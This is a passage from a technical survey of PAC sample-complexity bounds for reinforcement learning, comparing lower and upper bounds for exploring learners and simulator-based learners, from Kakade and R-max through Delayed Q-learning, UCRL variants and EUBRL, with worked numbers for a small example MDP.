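In Kakade's random MDP, a single success proves that the learner has found the right action. Strehl and colleagues built a family of MDPs in which no single outcome is conclusive. Each ordinary state has one safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 + ε. Every other action gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, except that in some states one of them gives 1 with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each choice, the learner moves to one of two dummy states, which return it to a random ordinary state. The learner must decide separately for each ordinary state whether any other action is better than the safe one.

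Each state is then a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions of unknown average reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, had already proved that finding an action within ε of the best among n takes on the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) tries in the worst case. This matches an upper bound from 2002. The bound grows with n because a learner that makes far fewer than n/ε² tries in total must try some action far fewer than 1/ε² times, which is too few to tell whether that action is the best.

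Strehl and colleagues transfer this result to MDPs by turning any exploring learner into a bandit algorithm. Suppose a learner chooses wrongly in some state at most m times, with high probability. Then we can run it for 2m + 1 visits to that state and pick the action it chose most often, which must be the best one. Since no bandit algorithm can succeed with too few tries, m must be at least on the order of A/ε². Adding up all the states gives

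(S·A/ε²)·ln(S/δ).

The logarithm contains S because the learner has to divide its failure probability among the states, as it did among the 20 coins in the first section.

This ε is unscaled, and the horizon doesn't appear in the bound. Replacing ε by εH gives S·A/(ε²H²), which is only 20 steps in the small example, weaker than Kakade's bound. Strehl and colleagues left out the horizon to simplify the analysis, and believed that a more careful proof would add a factor of H². The scaled bound would then be S·A/ε², or 2,000 steps in the example. This equals Kakade's number only because H and 1/ε are both 10. For ε = 0.01 it would be 200,000 steps, compared with Kakade's 20,000.

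Their proof also assumes that the learner's policy is deterministic at every step and changes only in the state it visited last. They expected the result to hold without these assumptions.

### The waiting state

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, removed both assumptions and included the horizon. Their basic MDP has four states.

- The learner makes its only real decision in the choice state. Every action leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability, except for one action that leads to the good state slightly more often.
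- The good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays 0. The learner stays in either for about H steps.
- It then goes to a waiting state, where no action has any effect. It stays there for about H steps as well, and then returns to the choice state.

With their transition probabilities, being in the good state rather than the bad one is worth exactly half of the maximum value until the learner leaves it. If an action's probability of reaching the good state is higher by Δ, its value is therefore higher by a little under Δ/2. For this difference to matter, Δ has to be on the order of ε, so the learner has to try each action on the order of 1/ε² times, as with the coins.

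Because of the waiting state, one wrong choice adds about H suboptimal steps to the count instead of one. The learner can't do anything wrong while it waits, but Kakade's definition compares its expected future reward with the best possible. If it is going to choose wrongly when the wait ends, that expected reward is already too low, so every step of the wait counts as suboptimal.

The proof must handle a learner whose plan depends on how long it waits. For instance, it might intend to choose correctly after an even number of steps and wrongly after an odd number. Lattimore and Hutter weight each possible waiting time by its probability and its discount, then add up the weights of the times after which the learner would choose wrongly. If this sum is at least half of the total weight when the wait begins, it stays at least a quarter of the total for the next H/16 steps, which is enough to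 keep the learner's value more than ε below the optimum. Most waits last that long. If the learner planned correctly in most of its waits, a majority vote over them would solve the bandit problem faster than the theorem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis allows.

Chaining many copies of the MDP together adds the factor S. In unscaled terms the bound is S·A/(ε²(1−γ)³), up to a logarithm of 1/δ. Scaling removes two of the three horizon factors and leaves

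S·A·H/ε²,

or 20,000 steps in the small example. This figure shows only how the formula grows. With the constants in the proof, the better action reaches the good state with probability 0.5 + 16ε, so the construction exists only for ε up to about 0.03.

The extra factor of H depends on the learner being stuck for a long time in the good or bad states its choices lead to. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) studies learners that can reset at any time, and notes that a lower-bound proof for this setting can't rely on such states. Its hard MDPs therefore lack this source of a horizon factor.

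### How far apart the bounds are

| Bound | With unscaled ε | With scaled ε | S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, deterministic (Kakade) | S·A·H | S·A·H | 200 |
| Lower, hidden actions (Kakade) | S·A·H²/ε | S·A·H/ε | 2,000 |
| Lower, coins (Strehl and colleagues) | S·A/ε² | S·A/(ε²H²) | 20 |
| Lower, waiting state (Lattimore and Hutter) | S·A·H³/ε² | S·A·H/ε² | 20,000 |
| Upper, R-max | S²A·H⁶/ε³ | S²A·H³/ε³ | 200,000,000 |

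The upper bound for R-max is 10,000 times the best lower bound. S contributes a factor of 10, H² a factor of 100, and 1/ε a factor of 10. The gap could mean that the lower bound is too low, that the analysis of R-max overestimates the samples it needs, or that R-max uses more samples than necessary.

The lower bound has the right dependence on H and ε for MDPs where each action has at most two possible next states. Lattimore and Hutter showed that in these MDPs a variant of UCRL, an optimistic algorithm, takes at most on the order of S·A·H/ε² suboptimal steps, up to logarithms. The hard MDPs in their lower bound belong to this class, so the two bounds match within it. Strehl and colleagues had asked whether some MDPs require 1/ε³ steps, as the bound for R-max would allow, and suggested that any such MDPs would demand planning far ahead. The upper bound shows that no MDP in this class requires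 that many steps.

For other MDPs, the upper bound in the journal version by Lattimore and Hutter replaces S·A with the number of nonzero transition probabilities. If all 200 entries in the small example's table are nonzero, this bound is 200,000 steps, ten times the lower bound. The remaining gap is a factor of S.

Kakade had tried to remove this factor in his thesis. R-max plans with at most S partial models in a run. If we could list these models before seeing any data, the number of tries per action would need to grow only with the logarithm of S. But which states become known depends on the data, and even visit counts can reveal the outcomes. Suppose state 1 leads back to itself or on to state 2 with equal probability, and state 2 always leads to state 1. If the learner starts in state 1 and has left it 100 times and state 2 47 times, it must have moved from 1 to 2 either 47 or 48 times.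 Choosing the known states by their visit counts is therefore almost the same as choosing them by the estimates.

The safe approach is to require accuracy for every possible set of known states. There are 2^S such sets, and log 2^S is proportional to S, so the bound again has a factor of S. Delayed Q-learning, a model-free algorithm, avoids this factor, but its published bound is worse in H and ε.

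### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound applies to the hardest MDP in a class, and which MDP is hardest can depend on the algorithm. It implies nothing about any particular MDP. For example, if every action in every state gives a reward of 0.5, no learner ever takes a suboptimal step, however many states there are.

The hard MDP also changes with ε. Kakade's bound is 100 times larger for ε = 0.001 than for ε = 0.1, but it applies to a different MDP, in which the hidden transitions are 100 times rarer. In the MDP where the hidden transitions have probability 0.04, a learner that has found the hidden actions doesn't need to explore further, however small ε is. Lower bounds for one given MDP need a different kind of proof, and *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) gives one for the deterministic case.

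The theorems allow a learner to take few suboptimal steps on some runs. Lattimore and Hutter prove that on some MDP the number of suboptimal steps reaches their bound with probability at least δ. With δ = 0.05, a learner could stay below the bound 95% of the time. The result still rules out a better PAC-MDP guarantee, because such a guarantee must hold with probability above 1 − δ.

Finally, the hard MDPs consist of unrelated problems, so what the learner finds out in one state doesn't help it in another. This is why every lower bound here contains the factor S·A. In contrast, a robot that has learned how one door opens can usually guess how the next one does. The lower bounds don't apply to a learner that can rely on such regularities, so it may need far fewer than S·A·H/ε² steps.

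## Learning from a simulator

R-max has to reach a state before it can try an action there. A simulator can be called on any state and action, so the learner only has to do the estimation. In the small example, estimates as good as R-max's take 100,000 calls for each of the 20 state-action pairs, or 2 million in total, while the bound for R-max is 200 million suboptimal steps. The bound is larger by a factor of H/ε, or 100, because it includes the steps R-max may need to reach the states.

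Even 2 million is far more than necessary. The simulator bound from the first section comes to only 20,000, without constants and logarithms.

### Two ways to use the same samples

Kearns and Singh's *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* (1999) took up an old argument over whether a learner should estimate a model of its environment. Some researchers preferred model-free methods such as Q-learning because they thought learning an accurate model must take more experience than learning a good policy. Others preferred to estimate a model because the learner can then plan for as long as it likes without new data and can reuse the model when the rewards change. Neither side had a bound on the number of samples its methods needed.

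To compare the methods fairly, Kearns and Singh gave both the same ideal data. Each call to their parallel sampler returns one random next state for every state-action pair, so in the small example one call produces 20 transitions.

The model-based method calls the sampler m times for each state-action pair, counts how often each next state came up, and runs value iteration on the resulting table. The model-free method, phased Q-learning, stores only one value for each pair, or 20 numbers instead of 200. In each phase it draws m new samples of every pair, averages its current values for the next states, uses that average in the Bellman equation in place of the true expected value, and discards the samples.

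If we treat the horizon as a constant, as Kearns and Singh do, the model-based method needs on the order of log(S/δ)/ε² samples of each state-action pair, plus a very small term in ε. Phased Q-learning needs log(1/ε) times as many because it uses new samples in every phase. For both methods, the total grows only slightly faster than S·A, although the transition table has S²A entries. Kearns and Singh concluded that neither method has a significant advantage over the other.

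They also sketched the case where the learner has no sampler and follows one fixed exploration policy through a stream of experience. The learner waits until the policy has tried every state-action pair, which is equivalent to one call to the sampler. This multiplies the bound by a polynomial in T/ρ, where T is the policy's mixing time and ρ is the share of steps it spends on the pair it tries least. In a 20-state combination lock with two actions, a policy that acts at random is in the last state on about one step in a million, so the factor is very large. The factor depends only on the policy that collects the data, so a better learning algorithm can't reduce it.

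### A poor model can give a good policy

Suppose an MDP has a million states, and some action leads to each of them with equal probability. After 1,000 samples, the estimated row for that action has at most 1,000 nonzero entries. Each is at least 0.001, although the true probability is one millionth, and the rest are zero. The absolute errors in the row add up to almost 2, the maximum possible. Kearns and Singh call such a model "a terrible approximation to the true transition probabilities".

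Even so, a learner that only needs the average value of the next state can estimate it to within 0.06 from 1,000 samples, with a probability of more than 99%. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters measures average opinion well without showing what most individual voters think.

The proof that such averages are enough has three steps. It assumes the learner knows the rewards, which take few samples to estimate. Let V* be the optimal values in the real MDP and V̂ the optimal values in the estimated MDP. For a given state-action pair, let PV* be the true expected value of V* at the next state, and P̂V* the average of V* over the m sampled next states.

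1. V* is a fixed list of numbers between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, P̂V* is therefore within τ of PV*, except with probability at most 2e^(−2mτ²). With m = ln(2SA/δ)/(2τ²) samples of each pair, this holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Let e be the largest error in the estimated value of any action. For each pair, the error is γ·[(PV* − P̂V*) + P̂(V* − V̂)]. The first difference is at most τ. The second part is an average of errors in the values of states, so it is at most e. Therefore e ≤ γτ + γe, which gives e ≤ γτ/(1−γ), or 9τ in the example.
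3. As the first section explained, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value loses at most 2e/(1−γ). In the example this is 180τ, so τ must be about 0.00056.

The proof doesn't require any row of the table to be accurate, and the number of samples per state-action pair, m, grows only logarithmically with S. The total is on the order of S·A·H⁴/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

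The same samples can be used to plan for several reward functions. Each reward function has its own fixed V*, so planning for L of them only changes SA to SAL inside the logarithm. For the small example with δ = 0.05, planning for 1,000 reward functions takes about twice as many samples as planning for one. But someone has to choose the reward functions before looking at the data.

For a small MDP, the argument based on V* isn't an improvement. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, proves that S²A·H²/ε² samples are enough to estimate every row accurately, and therefore the value of every policy. In the example, this is the 2 million samples that R-max's standard requires, while the argument based on V* needs S·A·H⁴/ε², or 20 million. It needs fewer samples only when S is larger than H², which is 100 in the example. Its bound grows quickly with the horizon because steps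 2 and 3 each multiply the error by about H.

### Why R-max cannot use the same argument

Kakade devoted a chapter of his thesis to whether R-max needs accurate estimates of the transition matrix's rows. R-max also plans with an estimated model and needs only a good policy from each plan.

As the previous section explained, it would not need them if we could list its sets of known states before drawing any samples.

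Kakade also showed that learning from a single stream is not in itself an obstacle. If we draw m samples of every pair in advance and hand them out in order, one each time the learner tries that pair, the learner's experience has exactly the same distribution as when the samples are drawn during learning. So samples that are good enough for a list of sets we chose in advance are also good enough when they arrive in a stream.

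But R-max's sets depend on the data, which can bias the estimates. Suppose an action leads to 1,000 states with equal probability and the learner samples it 1,000 times. For any set of states chosen beforehand, the share of samples that land in it is a good estimate of the chance of reaching it. If we instead choose the set after sampling, to be the states that came up, the estimate is 100%, while the true chance is about 63%. In R-max the bias tends to go the other way, because a state that comes up less often than expected is likely to stay unknown for longer. The model therefore tends to understate the chance of reaching unknown states. The bias may well be small, but a proof has to bound it.

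One remedy is to use only samples that are far enough apart in time to be nearly independent. Kakade points out that this works for a learner with a fixed policy but can fail for an exploring learner, which may base its next action on something that happened arbitrarily long ago. He therefore used the safe approach from the previous section, which requires accuracy for every possible set and has a slightly worse dependence on H than the argument about rows.

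### How variance saves a factor of H

Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) settled how the sample complexity of learning with a simulator depends on the horizon. In *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, they derived upper and lower bounds of the same form, S·A·H/ε² with scaled ε. Previously, the best upper bounds were S·A·H²/ε² for estimating the optimal values and S·A·H⁴/ε² for finding a policy, and the best lower bound was S·A/ε².

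The improvement comes from tightening the three-step proof in two places. One is its use of Hoeffding's inequality, which relies only on the fact that values lie between 0 and 1. The average of m samples typically differs from the true mean by about σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. Bernstein's inequality takes σ into account, so it can give a tighter bound when σ is small.

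The proof also assumes that the estimates are as bad as possible on each of the roughly H steps that matter, so the errors add up to about H/√m. But σ can't be large on every step, because values can't keep jumping between 0 and 1. A state is worth nearly 1 only if the learner can expect to keep earning nearly the full reward, so the next state is almost always worth nearly 1 too.

The discounted total reward of a whole run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has a variance of at most 1/4. The surprises on different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the total, with later steps discounted more. If the variances of about H steps add up to a constant, σ² is on average about 1/H, and σ is about 1/√H. Then H errors of size 1/√(Hm) add up to √(H/m) instead of H/√m. Setting √(H/m) equal to ε gives m = H/ε², or 1,000 samples of each pair and 20,000 in total.

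A single state shows that the remaining factor of H is necessary. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 on every step, but on each step the learner has a 10% chance of moving permanently to a state with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the first state has a normalized value of 0.53. After 1,000 samples, the estimated probability of leaving is typically off by 0.0095, and the estimated value by 0.024. If the horizon is ten times as long, with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of leaving, the value is about the same, 0.50, but after 1,000 samples the estimate is typically off by 0.079. Reducing that error to 0.024 takes about eleven times as many samples. The hard MDPs of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues contain states like this one, which the learner rarely leaves.

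Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound for learners that explore has the same form, S·A·H/ε², although it counts suboptimal steps instead of samples. So their bound, the highest in the previous section, has no extra factor for having to move through the environment to reach states.

### From accurate values to a good policy

Accurate values don't immediately give a good policy, because step 3 multiplies the error by H again. To avoid this, a proof can compare the chosen policy's value in the estimated model with its true value. But the learner chose this policy using the samples, so the policy's values depend on the samples, and Jamieson warns that applying Hoeffding's inequality to those values would be incorrect. This is a milder version of Kakade's problem with R-max.

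Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoided it only for learners with on the order of S·H² samples of each state-action pair. That is 1,000 samples per pair in the small example, which such a learner needs anyway, but 100 million with a million states.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, removed this requirement with an imaginary MDP. It is a copy of the estimated MDP, except that an agent that reaches a chosen state s stays there and receives a constant reward u at every step. The copy doesn't use the samples from s, so its optimal values don't depend on them, and Bernstein's inequality applies to those samples and these values.

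If u equals V̂(s), the value of s in the estimated model, then the copy has the same optimal values as the estimated model. We don't know V̂(s) in advance, but we can make a copy for each value of u on a grid. Changing u by some amount changes the other values by at most that amount, so one of the copies is close enough. A grid of about H² values, here 100, is enough, and it adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

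The trick works because the samples from s affect the rest of the estimated MDP through a single number, V̂(s). In R-max, the samples also affect which states are known, and a short grid cannot cover all the possible sets of known states.

The result holds for any planning method that solves the estimated model to within about ε/H. It also confirms that the model itself can be poor, because once S exceeds H/ε² (1,000 states for H = 10 and ε = 0.1), the learner needs fewer samples than the transition table has entries. For the same H and ε, with a million states and two actions, the learner needs about 2 billion samples, while the table has 2 trillion entries.

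According to Agarwal and colleagues, the first method to achieve this bound for policies without needing so much data was model-free. Sidford and colleagues published it in 2018 as variance-reduced Q-value iteration. It estimates one update of all the values with many samples, then estimates only how much later updates differ from it. The differences are small and vary little, so a few samples are enough. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work on model-free methods. Standard Q-learning generally needs a factor of H more samples than the optimum, which would be 200,000 in the example, while a variance-reduced version is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

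### Small samples and the last logarithms

The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues applies only from about H² samples of each pair, which corresponds to a scaled accuracy of 1/√H. In the example, this threshold is 0.32, so the theorem covers a target of 0.1. But if H is 10,000, the threshold is 0.01. Reaching an accuracy of 0.1 should then need only H/ε² = 1 million samples of each pair, but the theorem gives no guarantee below 100 million.

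*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* reports that Li and colleagues lowered this threshold to about H samples of each pair, which covers every meaningful accuracy. In the small example, the guarantee begins at 200 total samples instead of 2,000. Their algorithms add small random changes to the rewards or to the choice of actions. The same paper gives a simpler proof for the method without such changes, with a bound that has the optimal form when δ is very small. The proof treats the estimated model as an average over many imaginary worlds, each containing one sampled next state for every pair, an idea taken from a planning method called trajectory trees.

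In *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (November 2026), Zurek and Chen proved the bound for every accuracy, without random changes and without logarithms of H or 1/ε, by replacing the grid of copies with two. The bound is now S·A·H·log(SA/δ)/ε².

Their proof uses the difference between u and the value an action in s would have if the other states had their values in the copy. If u rises by some amount, the other values rise by at most as much, and discounting shrinks their effect, so u minus the action's value always increases with u. This holds for both the action's real transition probabilities and the estimated ones. With the estimated ones, the difference is zero exactly when u equals the value of s in the estimated model. Zurek and Chen choose one u below this value and one above it, without using the action's samples, and show that with high probability the value lies between them. Since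 the difference under the real probabilities also increases with u, its values at the two ends bound its value at the point in between, which is the error they need to bound.

| Result | Samples, with scaled ε | Largest ε covered | S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row accurate (Jamieson) | S²A·H²/ε² | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Three-step proof with V* | S·A·H⁴/ε² | 1 | 20,000,000 |
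| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | S·A·H/ε² | 1/√(SH) = 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | S·A·H/ε² | 1/√H = 0.32 | 20,000 |
| Li and colleagues | S·A·H/ε² | 1 | 20,000 |
| Zurek and Chen | S·A·H/ε² | 1 | 20,000 |

Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound of the same form, including the factor log(SA/δ). They explain that they needed a new proof because the 2013 proof has gaps. Their lower bound covers learners that decide in advance how many samples of each pair to take. A learner that uses early results to focus on promising actions might do slightly better, since the lower bounds for such learners contain only log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ).

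The upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors, but the constants are huge. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound for the small example is 240 million samples rather than 20,000. The row-by-row argument, with its constants included, guarantees the same accuracy with about 4 million, so for ten states the crudest method has the best guarantee. With a million states, the row-by-row argument needs 11 billion samples of each pair, compared with 28 million for the matching upper bound. The lower bound applies only to accuracies finer than about 0.02. At ε = 0.01 it requires about 110 samples for the small example, while the best of these upper bounds is about 420 million. The bounds establish how the number of samples grows, but they leave the number needed for this example uncertain by a factor of several million.

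### Average reward

Removing the logarithm of H matters most when there is no discounting. A standard way to maximize average reward is to solve a discounted problem with a long horizon, and greater accuracy requires a longer horizon. Any logarithm of H in the discounted bound then becomes a logarithm of the number of samples.

Zurek and Chen prove a sharper bound, which is optimal up to constants. They show that span·S·A·log(SA/δ)/ε² samples are enough, where the span measures how much the starting state matters. The learner has to know a bound on the span to choose the horizon.

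A learner without this knowledge can compute the policy with the best long-run average in the estimated model. Zurek and Chen prove that this takes on the order of S·A·D/ε² samples, up to a logarithm of SA/δ, where D is the diameter. For the small example with D = 10, that is 20,000 samples, half as many as the 2024 algorithm from the section on E3 needs. The span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller, so a learner that knows the span can still need fewer samples.

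## Delayed Q-learning and the dependence on the number of states

The number of samples a learner needs from a simulator grows with S·A, but the bound for R-max, which learns from a single stream of experience, grows with S²A. Kakade left open whether every such learner needs the extra factor of S. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li, Wiewiora, Langford and Littman, 2006) answered the question with Delayed Q-learning, whose bound grows only with S·A.

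All earlier PAC-MDP algorithms kept a model. Strehl and Li call a learner model-free if its memory grows more slowly than the S²A numbers in a transition table. Delayed Q-learning stores five numbers for each state-action pair. In the small example, that makes 100 numbers, compared with 200 in the table. With a million states, it makes 10 million, compared with 2 trillion. The algorithm also does no planning, so each step takes very little computation.

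### How the algorithm works

The estimated value of every state-action pair starts at 1, the highest possible value. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate.

1. After each action it computes a target, which is (1−γ) times the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. It adds the target to a running total for that pair and leaves the estimate alone.
2. Once it has m targets for a pair, it compares their average with the estimate. If the estimate is higher by at least 2ε₁, where ε₁ is a small margin on the order of ε/H, the new estimate is the average plus ε₁. Otherwise the old estimate stays. In both cases the learner discards the batch.
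3. If an attempt fails and no estimate anywhere has changed since the batch began, the learner stops collecting targets for that pair until some estimate does change.

Ordinary Q-learning adjusts an estimate after every step, so a few unlucky outcomes can push a good action's estimate below that of a worse one. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then never try the good action again. Delayed Q-learning prevents this, with high probability, by averaging over a batch of samples and adding ε₁ to the average.

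The simplest case has one state and one action, with a reward of 0.2 on every step, so the true value is 0.2. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ε₁ = ε/(3H) = 1/300, the first batch averages 0.02 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.923. The second batch lowers it to 0.854. After 30 batches it is 0.266, and the next batch averages 0.259. The difference is just under 2ε₁, so the attempted update fails and the learner stops. The final estimate is 0.066 too high, which is within ε.

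Every successful update lowers an estimate by at least ε₁. Since estimates start at 1 and can't become negative, each pair has at most 1/ε₁ successful updates. That is 300 in this case, ten times as many as the learner made. Ignoring constants, the limit is H/ε, or 100 updates for each pair and 2,000 for the whole small example.

The third rule limits the number of failed attempts. A pair gets one attempt at the start and at most one more for each successful update of any pair, so the small example allows at most 20 × 2,001 = 40,020 attempts. With unlimited attempts, an unlucky batch would eventually produce a wrong estimate. Because the number is bounded, the proof can divide the failure probability among the attempts, and m grows only logarithmically with the bound.

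### Why a factor of S drops out

A batch only has to estimate one number, the average of the reward plus the value of the next state. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes on the order of 1/ε₁² = H²/ε² tries, or 10,000, regardless of the number of next states. As with a simulator, the values being averaged must not depend on the samples. Delayed Q-learning meets this condition, unlike R-max, because it uses each batch once and the proof compares the batch with values fixed before it began.

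The estimates stay optimistic after every update, meaning they are never below the true values. If the targets used the optimal values V*, their average would be within ε₁ of the pair's true value. Before the update, the learner's own estimates are at least as high as V*, so its average plus ε₁ is at least the true value.

The other comparison, with the estimates at the start of the batch, shows that the learner corrects large errors. A pair is overrated if its estimate exceeds by more than 3ε₁ the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from the true transition probabilities and the current estimates. Estimates only go down, so targets collected later in the batch can't be higher than the starting estimates would have made them. If the pair was overrated when the batch began, the average target is at least 2ε₁ below the pair's estimate, and the update succeeds.

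The learner can't identify the overrated pairs, because that would require the true probabilities. But as long as it visits none of them, the discrepancies of up to 3ε₁ per step add up to at most 3ε₁H = ε, so its value is within about ε of an estimate that is at least V*. As with R-max, then, either the learner is nearly optimal, or it has a chance on the order of ε of visiting an overrated pair or changing an estimate within H steps. After a visit to an overrated pair, a successful update follows within 2m more visits to that pair, rather than m, because the current batch may have begun before the pair became overrated.

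| Quantity | R-max | Delayed Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per batch | S·H²/ε² = 10⁵ | H²/ε² = 10⁴ |
| Batches per pair | 1 | H/ε = 100 |
| Useful visits in total | S²A·H²/ε² = 2 × 10⁶ | S·A·H³/ε³ = 2 × 10⁷ |
| Attempts to reach them | S²A·H²/ε³ = 2 × 10⁷ | S·A·H³/ε⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ |
| Suboptimal steps | S²A·H³/ε³ = 2 × 10⁸ | S·A·H⁴/ε⁴ = 2 × 10⁹ |

Strehl and Li state the bound for unscaled values as S·A/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). In the small example it is ten times larger than the bound for R-max. R-max collects one large batch of samples per state-action pair, which adds a factor of S to its bound, while Delayed Q-learning collects many small batches, which adds a factor of H/ε. The two bounds are therefore equal when S = H/ε, here 100 states. With a million states, the bound is 2 × 10¹⁸ for R-max and 2 × 10¹⁴ for Delayed Q-learning, and the latter is still far above the lower bound of 2 × 10⁹.

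The number of updates depends on how far the estimates have to fall, and Strehl and colleagues later used this to tighten the bound. They replaced S·A with the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the initial estimate minus the best value available in that state. If the best value is 0.8 everywhere, an estimate that starts at 1 is only 0.2 too high, and the bound for the small example drops from 2 billion to 400 million. Their bound for R-max doesn't improve in this way, because R-max needs a full batch for a pair however inflated its initial value is.

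### Small batches in a model-based learner

For a few years, a model-free algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, had the best proven dependence on S. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, found this strange, since a learner with a model can immediately use what it learns in one state to revise its plans in all the others. They suspected that the proofs were the cause, and changed R-max so that small batches of samples would be enough.

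Their algorithm, Mormax, fills in a pair's row of the table after about H²/ε² tries instead of S·H²/ε². It then keeps collecting fresh batches for that pair. When a batch is full, the learner considers replacing the row only if another part of the model has changed since it last considered doing so and the pair's value in the model has dropped noticeably. It plans with the new row and adopts it unless that would raise the pair's value. As in Delayed Q-learning, the values are fixed before the samples arrive.

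Szita and Szepesvári's published bound is S·A·H⁴/ε² with scaled values, or 20 million steps in the small example, a tenth of the bound for R-max. However, the paper omits the proof of the lemma that counts suboptimal steps. The rest of the argument allows H/ε updates per state-action pair, and counting suboptimal steps as in the analysis of Delayed Q-learning would then give S·A·H⁴/ε⁴, or 2 billion steps. The smaller bound therefore depends on the missing proof. Later papers cite it unchanged, and newer bounds have improved on it. Szita and Szepesvári doubt that discarding old samples makes sense in practice, although their proof depends on it.

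### Closing in on the lower bound

In 2012, Lattimore and Hutter analyzed a variant of UCRL (Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning) that doesn't discard data. It keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability and follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP within those ranges. Computing the ranges with Bernstein's inequality saves a factor of H, as it does with a simulator. Errors matter less at state-action pairs that the algorithm's plan is expected to visit less often, and the proof adjusts the required number of tries accordingly.

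Lattimore and Hutter's bound matches the lower bound if every action has at most two possible next states. The proof also assumes that the learner knows which two. Each row of the table then contains a single unknown number, so estimating a row accurately takes no more samples than estimating an average accurately. To cover all MDPs, they replace each action with a tree of about 2S extra states, each with two possible next states. The learner then has about S times as many rows to learn, and the bound becomes S²A·H/ε². They considered the restriction to two next states unnecessary but saw no easy way to remove it.

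Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, removed it without using a model. Their algorithm updates an estimate at the end of a batch, as Delayed Q-learning does, but its bonus shrinks as the batches grow. The early targets in a batch go out of date because the estimates of the next states keep falling. Short batches have fresher targets but more noise, so the algorithm uses long and short batches side by side. If the short ones are B times shorter, the noise contributes an amount proportional to B·H⁴ to the bound and the outdated targets an amount proportional to H⁵/B (in unscaled terms). The two are equal at B = √H. This gives a bound of S·A·H^3.5/ε² with scaled values, for every accuracy, or about 6.3 million steps in the small example.

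Their more elaborate version first learns a rough reference estimate of the optimal values and then uses the short batches only to estimate the difference from it. The difference is small and varies little, so the noise matters much less. This version reaches the lower bound, but only when ε is smaller than an unspecified polynomial in 1/S, 1/A and 1/H.

*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) gives an explicit condition instead. Its Bayesian algorithm starts with a probability distribution over possible MDPs, updates it with every observation, and plans with the average of these MDPs. Most optimistic learners add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, but EUBRL takes a weighted average of the estimated reward and the uncertainty. For a state-action pair it has hardly tried, most of the weight is on the uncertainty, so an unreliable reward estimate has little influence. In the version behind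 the main theorem, the weight on uncertainty falls like 1/√n with the number of tries n, so after 25 tries it is a fifth of what it was after one.

With scaled values the bound is

S·A·H/ε² + S²A·H/ε.

In the small example both terms are 20,000, and the total of 40,000 steps is twice the lower bound. The first term dominates when ε is below 1/S. Zhang and colleagues had already matched the lower bound without a simulator for very small ε, so Ma and Lee's description of their algorithm as the first to do so isn't quite right. But Ma and Lee's condition is much milder and easy to check. The drawback is the memory and computation required, because EUBRL stores a model and replans after every step.

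| Algorithm | Suboptimal steps, scaled ε | Holds for | S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | S·A·H⁴/ε⁴ | all MDPs | 2,000,000,000 |
| R-max | S²A·H³/ε³ | all MDPs | 200,000,000 |
| Mormax | S·A·H⁴/ε² | all MDPs | 20,000,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, simpler version | S·A·H^3.5/ε² | all MDPs | 6,300,000 |
| UCRL variant | S²A·H/ε² | all MDPs | 200,000 |
| EUBRL | S·A·H/ε² + S²A·H/ε | all MDPs | 40,000 |
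| UCRL variant | S·A·H/ε² | two next states per action | 20,000 |
| Lower bound | S·A·H/ε² | | 20,000 |

These bounds leave a gap only when ε is larger than about 1/S. In that range, EUBRL's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about S·ε, while the simpler bound of Zhang and colleagues exceeds it by a factor of about H^2.5, regardless of S. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, EUBRL has the better bound up to about 3,200 states. Beyond that, the gap stays at a factor of about 316, and it isn't known whether better algorithms or a higher lower bound would close it.

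The newer bounds also use a slightly different count from Kakade's. Zhang and colleagues, like Ma and Lee, judge each step by the value of the learner's current policy, as if the learner would follow it forever, whereas Kakade's count takes into account the changes the learner will make later.

### When the reward comes later

A learner that must collect its data before it knows the rewards can't avoid the factor S². *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that explores for some episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must produce a nearly optimal policy from the recorded data alone. The same data must work for every reward function. Jin and colleagues have in mind engineers who adjust the rewards by trial and error until a system behaves as intended, and who would otherwise have to collect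 new data after every adjustment.

Accurate estimates of averages fixed in advance are no longer enough here. In the simulator example, 1,000 tries of an action with a million equally likely next states gave a good estimate of any such average. But someone who has seen the data can assign a reward of 1 to the states that never came up and 0 to the rest. The learner then estimates the action's average reward as 0, when the true average is about 0.999.

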